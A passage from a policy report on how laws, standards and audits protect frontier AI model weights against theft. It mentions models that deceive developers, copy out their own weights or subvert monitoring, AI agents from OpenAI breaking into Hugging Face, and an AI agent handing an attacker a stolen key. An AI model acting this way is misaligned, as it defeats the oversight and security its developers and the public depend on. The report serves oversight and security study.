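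The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, from April 2024, gives more practical advice. The agency wrote it with the FBI, CISA and partners in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It advises organisations to isolate the storage of weights aggressively, for instance in a separate enclave or a dedicated security device, and to make the interfaces to weights return no more data than necessary. However, it is mainly for organisations that run AI systems made by others, and it does not grade its advice by how dangerous the model is.

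Britain's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, from January 2025, has 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. It divides responsibilities among developers, operators and those who look after data. Developers "shall" put proportionate protections in place where weights are confidential, but the Code is voluntary, and "shall" marks only what a company must do to claim that it follows the Code. It is the broadest of the three documents and the least specific about theft. A small firm with a customer-service chatbot could use it, but a frontier laboratory's security team would already know most of what it contains.

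None of the three documents treats a model's ability to deceive as a reason for stronger protection. The NSA's sheet is probably the most useful for a developer that wants to stop people from copying its weights, and NIST's draft is the best guide to how much protection to use.

Advice can become binding when a law refers to it. The 2025 export rule required operators to follow "all best practices" in the NSA's sheet. Referring to existing guidance is quick, and the engineers who write it know more about networks than legislators do. But advice contains phrases such as "as feasible", which help operators who want to comply but are nearly impossible to enforce. SB 53 makes a weaker connection by requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. A company that ignored all such advice would still have to publish an account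 showing that it had.

### China

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to prevent unauthorised access and to keep data from being leaked, stolen or altered. The law predates concern about model weights, but it should cover them because a weights file on a company's server is data on a network. Operators grade their systems on a five-level scale according to the damage a breach would do to citizens, public order or national security, and higher grades require stronger protection.

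Grading by possible harm is closer to Google DeepMind's approach than to a compute threshold. But the scale fits stolen models poorly because it was made for harm caused directly by a system's failure or exposure, whereas stolen weights cause harm later, through the thief's copy. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI that supports research and calls for better risk assessment and safety supervision, but prescribes no protections for models.

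China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, cover training data, the content of answers and users' rights rather than model theft. They require security assessments and filings for services that could influence public opinion. Developers that do not offer a service to the public are exempt, so the measures would not apply to a model still in the laboratory. China regulates deception mainly through rules on content, which require labels on AI-generated material and prohibit fake news.

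China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework lists the stealing and altering of a model's parameters and structure among the risks of AI. A national standards committee published the framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later.

China also requires companies to get a licence before exporting anything in its catalogue of controlled technologies, which since 2020 has included some kinds of AI, such as personalised recommendation. The authorities have evidently not used these controls to stop DeepSeek and Alibaba from publishing the weights of many of their models, and a requirement to prevent theft would not protect models whose weights are already public.

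### Security standards and controls on release

| Instrument | Kind | Effect on the security of weights | Role of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Disclosure duty | Developer must publish its practices and keep to them | Reportable if the model deceives its developer |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Disclosure duty | Much as in California | Very probably as in California |
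| US, Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Disclosure duty | Developer had to report its protections | One possible reason for coverage |
| US, 2025 export rule (unenforced) | Export restriction with a security duty | Detailed standard for some data centres | None |
| US, Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary disclosure to the government | None for developers' own copies, as far as is public | None |
| US, June 2026 order to Anthropic | Export restriction | None | None |
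| US, section 1513 | Security duty, once in contracts | Framework for AI that the Pentagon buys | None |
| NIST draft, NSA sheet, UK Code | Advice | Recommended protections | None |
| China, Cybersecurity Law | Security duty | General protection of networks and data | None |
| China, Interim Measures | Disclosure duty, with rules on content | None specific to weights | Through rules on content |
| China, AI Safety Governance Framework | Advice | Names theft of parameters as a risk | Not a reason for protecting weights |
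| China, export catalogue | Export restriction | None | None |

The strictest security duty on the largest American developers therefore comes from the EU. Those that signed the EU's Code have promised to protect their weights against insiders and well-equipped criminal gangs. Americans benefit from that promise too, because a company holds much the same weights for its European and American customers. A developer that sold nothing in Europe or to the Pentagon would have no comparable duty and would have only the framework it wrote for California.

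## How compliance is checked

A developer can break a security promise without outsiders noticing, and sometimes without realizing it. Checking compliance requires finding out whether the protections exist and whether they would stop the attackers they are meant for. Most of the evidence that regulators and the public receive concerns only whether the protections exist.

### Six kinds of evidence

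The table runs from the weakest to the strongest evidence that a developer's weights are safe.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | What the developer has promised | Whether it does any of it |
| Incident reports | That a protection failed | Thefts that nobody noticed |
| Document review | Whether the plan would work if carried out | Whether the documents match the machines |
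| Certification | That the company follows a security process, at least where the auditor looked | Whether the process would stop a given attacker |
| Continuous proof from hardware | Which software each machine is running | Everything outside the chip |
| Hostile testing by outsiders | Whether a particular team could get in | Whether a better team could |

The order is debatable, especially for incident reports, because a report that someone has stolen the weights is conclusive evidence that security failed, but the absence of reports is little evidence that it worked.

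The best-known certificate is for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover, assesses its own risks, and picks controls from a list of 93, giving reasons for any it leaves out. An accredited auditor checks a sample of the evidence and comes back every year, and the certificate lasts three years. This is a good way to catch neglect, such as accounts that still work after their owners have left. But the standard doesn't specify which kinds of attacker a company must defend against, so a company that plans only for amateurs can hold the same certificate as one that plans for spies.

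American companies often use SOC 2. A Type I report covers the design of a company's controls on a single date, and a Type II report covers how well they worked over several months. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said in February that it had a Type I certification and that its controls included strong logins and a list of approved devices. The next month, an attacker stole a key to its account for publicly available models.

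METR (2026) explained in August that one of its researchers had put the key on a personal cloud machine, where a flaw in an AI-written app silently disabled the login check. The attacker got the key by asking an AI agent on the machine for it, then used about $600,000 of computing credits in three weeks before METR noticed. Staff were used to heavy traffic and odd error messages, and the developer had donated the credits, so there was no bill to alert them. An audit of METR's official systems would probably have missed that machine.

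Hostile testers look for weaknesses the company has forgotten. A successful break-in proves that a weakness exists, but how much a failed one shows depends on the team's skill, time and budget. If ten experienced people with $1 million fail after several months, that is nearly direct evidence of SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. A failed two-week attempt by two contractors is little evidence of security above SL2. Nobody can buy a realistic test of SL5, because no private team has 1,000 people and $1 billion.

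At the top security levels, inspectors have to rely more on the system's design and on attestation, in which a chip signs a record of the software it has loaded. Inspectors can check these records at any time without seeing the weights, whereas an audit or test covers only a limited period. However, someone who steals the signing key can forge the records, and even genuine records would not reveal a bribed engineer or a copy of the weights on someone's laptop.

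### Why "no theft detected" is weak evidence

Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone compromised a developer's systems last year, and that the developer would fail to notice a compromise 70% of the time. Its record can be clean because nobody got in, which has a probability of 80%, or because somebody got in unnoticed, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. Given a clean record, the chance of a compromise is

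0.14 / (0.80 + 0.14) ≈ 15%.

A year without a known theft has lowered the probability by only five percentage points.

Further clean searches lower the probability of a compromise slowly. If an outside firm made a second, independent search that was just as likely to miss a compromise, and found nothing, the probability would fall to about 11%. Getting it below 5% would take five clean searches in all. In practice the searches would not be independent, because they would all use much the same logs, and an intruder who had altered the logs could escape detection in all of them.

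Measuring the 70% is more useful. A developer can have a friendly team try to steal a decoy file and count how often the security staff notice. If the staff caught nine staged thefts out of ten, a clean record would lower the probability of a real compromise from 20% to about 2%. Ten trials is a small sample, and a foreign intelligence service would be more careful than most testers, so the true probability would be higher. Still, an inspector learns more from staged thefts than from a developer's statement that it has had no incidents.

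### The EU procedure

In the EU, compliance checks start with paperwork. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice for the most capable models, requires a developer to finalise its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a covered model, and at least two weeks before putting that model on the market. The developer must also record any changes to the framework and the reasons for them.

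By the time the model goes on sale, the developer also sends the AI Office its model report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report covers the Security Goal (the attackers the developer means to stop), the protections, and any available reports by outside security reviewers. The Code lists such reviews among its security measures but lets a developer substitute other measures, so the AI Office could receive a report on defences that only the developer has tested.

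If someone steals the weights, or the model copies them out itself, the developer must send the AI Office a first report within five days. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code requires these reports even if nobody was hurt, so it covers thefts that the American state laws miss.

The five-day reporting period begins only when the developer learns of the theft. A company that searches hard for intruders will have more to report than one that barely looks, so a regulator that punished every report would reward lax monitoring. A recital in the Code addresses part of this problem by recognising that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also states that evidence may be lost or overwritten before anyone notices an incident, so developers must keep records from the start.

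The AI Office can also investigate itself. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information, and the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't answer or gives incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, or there is reason to suspect a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can get access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

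These powers are better suited to testing how a model behaves than how well a company guards it. Sending questions to a model through an API does not show who can copy its weights. Access to source code is more helpful, since an expert could look for flaws in the software that handles the weights, but Article 92 does not mention visiting a data centre or trying to break into one. The Office's best tool for checking security is probably its power to demand information, which it can use to request access logs, lists of copies and the full results of hostile tests.

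Employees can also give the AI Office information about compliance. The Office opened a dedicated whistleblower channel in November 2025, as the experts who led the drafting of the Code had recommended. An engineer could use it to report that a colleague keeps model weights on a laptop, which is unlikely to appear in a model report.

### Who checks in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but much of the developers' compliance may go unchecked.

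| | EU | California | New York (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the developer's account | AI Office, almost always without redactions | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions |
| Who can ask for more | AI Office | Attorney General, in an enforcement case | Attorney General; new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting stolen weights | 5 days | 15 days, if someone dies or is injured | 72 hours, if the theft causes harm |
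| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In California, only the Attorney General can seek penalties, and no official routinely examines developers' defences. The Attorney General would therefore have to learn of a broken promise from someone else, most likely a whistleblower or the victims of a theft. New York's new office should have staff who follow the subject all year, but it is too early to tell whether they will examine how AI companies protect their weights.

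Both laws also depend on how the developer words its own framework. An Attorney General would find it very hard to prove that a company broke a promise to use "appropriate" security. Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation in California.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

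That study looked at what the frameworks commit companies to do. Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI read the frameworks of 12 developers and scored each against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. A framework could score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others reviewed them for consistency.

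Anthropic got the highest overall score (34%), just ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere got the lowest (8%). The median was 18%. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall comes from companies not promising what a competitor already promises.

The study calls protections against theft and self-exfiltration "containment measures". Several criteria deal with them:

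| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| How secure a model must be at each level of capability | G42, 90% | Google DeepMind and Meta 75%, OpenAI 10% |
| The protections themselves | Amazon, 74% | Microsoft 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40%, Meta 10%, xAI and Naver 0% |
| Proof that the protections are sufficient | Amazon, 50% | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 25%, the other eight 10% or less |
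| Checks by outsiders | Anthropic and OpenAI, 25% | All others lower |

Meta explained quite well how secure its models should be but said very little about how it would secure them. Amazon scored 74% for providing nearly three pages of detail, including the type of encryption, and 50% for using mathematical methods to verify some of its protections.

Scores are lower on the criteria closer to what a regulator would need to know. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leaders on outside checks, did not firmly commit to them at every level. Anthropic said it expected independent audits but did not require them. OpenAI required them for models with "high" capability but gave no detail for the more dangerous "critical" models.

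Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so their scores don't measure how well each company protects its weights. A company with excellent security would score poorly if its framework was short, and a company would score well for detailed promises even if it broke them. They also scored whether a commitment existed, not whether it was a good one. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, which came first on one of the security criteria. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they scored. The study is best read as a measure of how much an outsider could hold each company to, which was very little.

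One of the results was unanimous. All 12 companies scored 0% for committing not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

### The assessors of late 2026

Outside evaluators gained much greater access to two of those companies the following autumn. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access". In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving such access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed in November by reaching agreements with four organisations.

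| Assessor | Subject | Relevance to theft |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Indirect: research ability is a common reason for tighter security |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developer's controls, and whether monitoring would reveal it | Models as insiders |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; probably a further test of its monitoring | Models as insiders |
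| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal signals of models during training | Little |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Which models count as deceptive |

None of these subjects includes theft of weights by people. The nearest is the work on models that might subvert their controls, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as a four-month project for a team of six. If Apollo found that a model could act against OpenAI without the company's monitors detecting it, that would be important evidence about self-exfiltration, but it would not show whether a criminal gang could get the weights by bribing an administrator. These organisations specialise in the behaviour of AI models, not in breaking into networks. Developers may well hire other firms privately to try to break into their networks, but the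 public does not see the results.

A rule like the one Park and colleagues proposed would require checking whether the developer has correctly judged how well a model can deceive and whether it protects that model well enough. Transluce's project comes closest to the first check. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, with a handful of models, their raw chains of thought and some of OpenAI's private tests. If those tests miss deception, OpenAI cannot reliably decide which models are deceptive enough to need extra security. The project covers a model's behaviour more than its ability to persuade people, so it would be only part of the first check.

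The second check is missing, although it may be the easier one to carry out. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies puts "the cart before the horse", because there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could prove false. This is a fair objection to audits of a model's motives, but a much weaker one to audits of security. If a company states that at most 50 people can read the weights, an auditor with the right access could find out in a few days whether that is true.

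### Access and redactions

Assessors have less access at OpenAI than Altman's promise suggested, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

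Access to employees matters a great deal when checking security, because they may know of lapses that the documents don't show. For example, a document may state that two people approve every copy of the weights, while the engineers know that one of them approves every request without reading it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI made voluntarily, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. This seems right, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

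Developers' rights over what assessors publish have changed quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto the whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing. The terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state that redactions had affected the supporting evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers.

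Apollo must accept OpenAI's redactions of confidential information, even when that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Transluce can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models for which theft matters most. However, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings.

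The right to disclose that redactions were important is valuable because readers who learn that most of the evidence is missing can at least trust the conclusion less, or only as far as they trust METR.

### The inspection dilemma

Some secrecy is justified, more so for security than for most subjects. An inspector needs to know where the weights are, who can access them, which alarms protect them and which flaws remain unfixed. Publishing this information would help a thief, but nobody else can check a developer's claims if it keeps the information to itself.

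Showing the list to inspectors in confidence creates a different risk, because a thief can then steal it from them. Suppose a developer admits five organisations, and each has a 3% chance per year of a break-in that exposes what it holds. The chance that at least one of them leaks is

1 − 0.97<sup>5</sup> ≈ 14%.

METR's experience shows that this is a practical concern. In May 2026, two months after its key was stolen, hackers launched a sustained campaign against it, apparently for money and possibly for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to look for flaws and tried to phish its staff. At about the same time, METR had accidentally opened a route to unpublished data, including some sensitive material from non-public models. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it for a reward. The hackers had tried the same route in passing, but METR saw no sign that they had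 discovered the flaw. METR has since hired a head of security and moved its public services to a separate system.

Confidentiality rules limit how much any one leak can reveal. METR sorts its information into six levels. Only the people evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and everyone else at METR knows it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions, because even confirming that METR does not have access to a model reveals information. These rules work better against gossip and careless sharing than against an intruder who takes over a project member's account.

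Inspecting on the developer's premises gives more protection, because the evidence never reaches the inspector's own network. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure on-site environment among its protocols, and Transluce's staff will use devices that OpenAI supplies. A hacker who broke into Transluce's offices should therefore find little about OpenAI's defences.

Inspectors who will see unreleased models are insiders, so they need the same vetting as employees with similar access. OpenAI reviews and approves each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. This gives the company a say in who inspects it, and a company that owns the inspectors' computers could also watch what they look at. A regulator could reduce the company's influence over the selection by vetting a pool of inspectors itself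 and choosing which of them to send.

Assessors also need to delay publishing their findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers have long worked this way, since a flaw is most dangerous between its announcement and its repair. The delay should have a limit, or a developer could keep a finding unpublished by never fixing the flaw.

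The AI Office's files will hold the Security Goals and protections of most of the world's leading developers, so a spy who got into them could see which companies had prepared only for attacks by criminals. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to request only what they strictly need, protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. It would be safer for officials to read the most sensitive details, such as the results of a successful hostile test, at the developer's site and keep only their own conclusions.

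The public can get useful information without the dangerous details. A developer could publish the class of attacker it planned for, the size and budget of the team that tested its defences, and whether an independent inspector agreed that it had met its goal. Someone trustworthy would also have to check what it left out. For example, in March METR (2026) read the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed whether the stated reasons for the redactions were sound. But the share of staged thefts that a developer catches should probably go only to the regulator, because a low figure would encourage real thieves.
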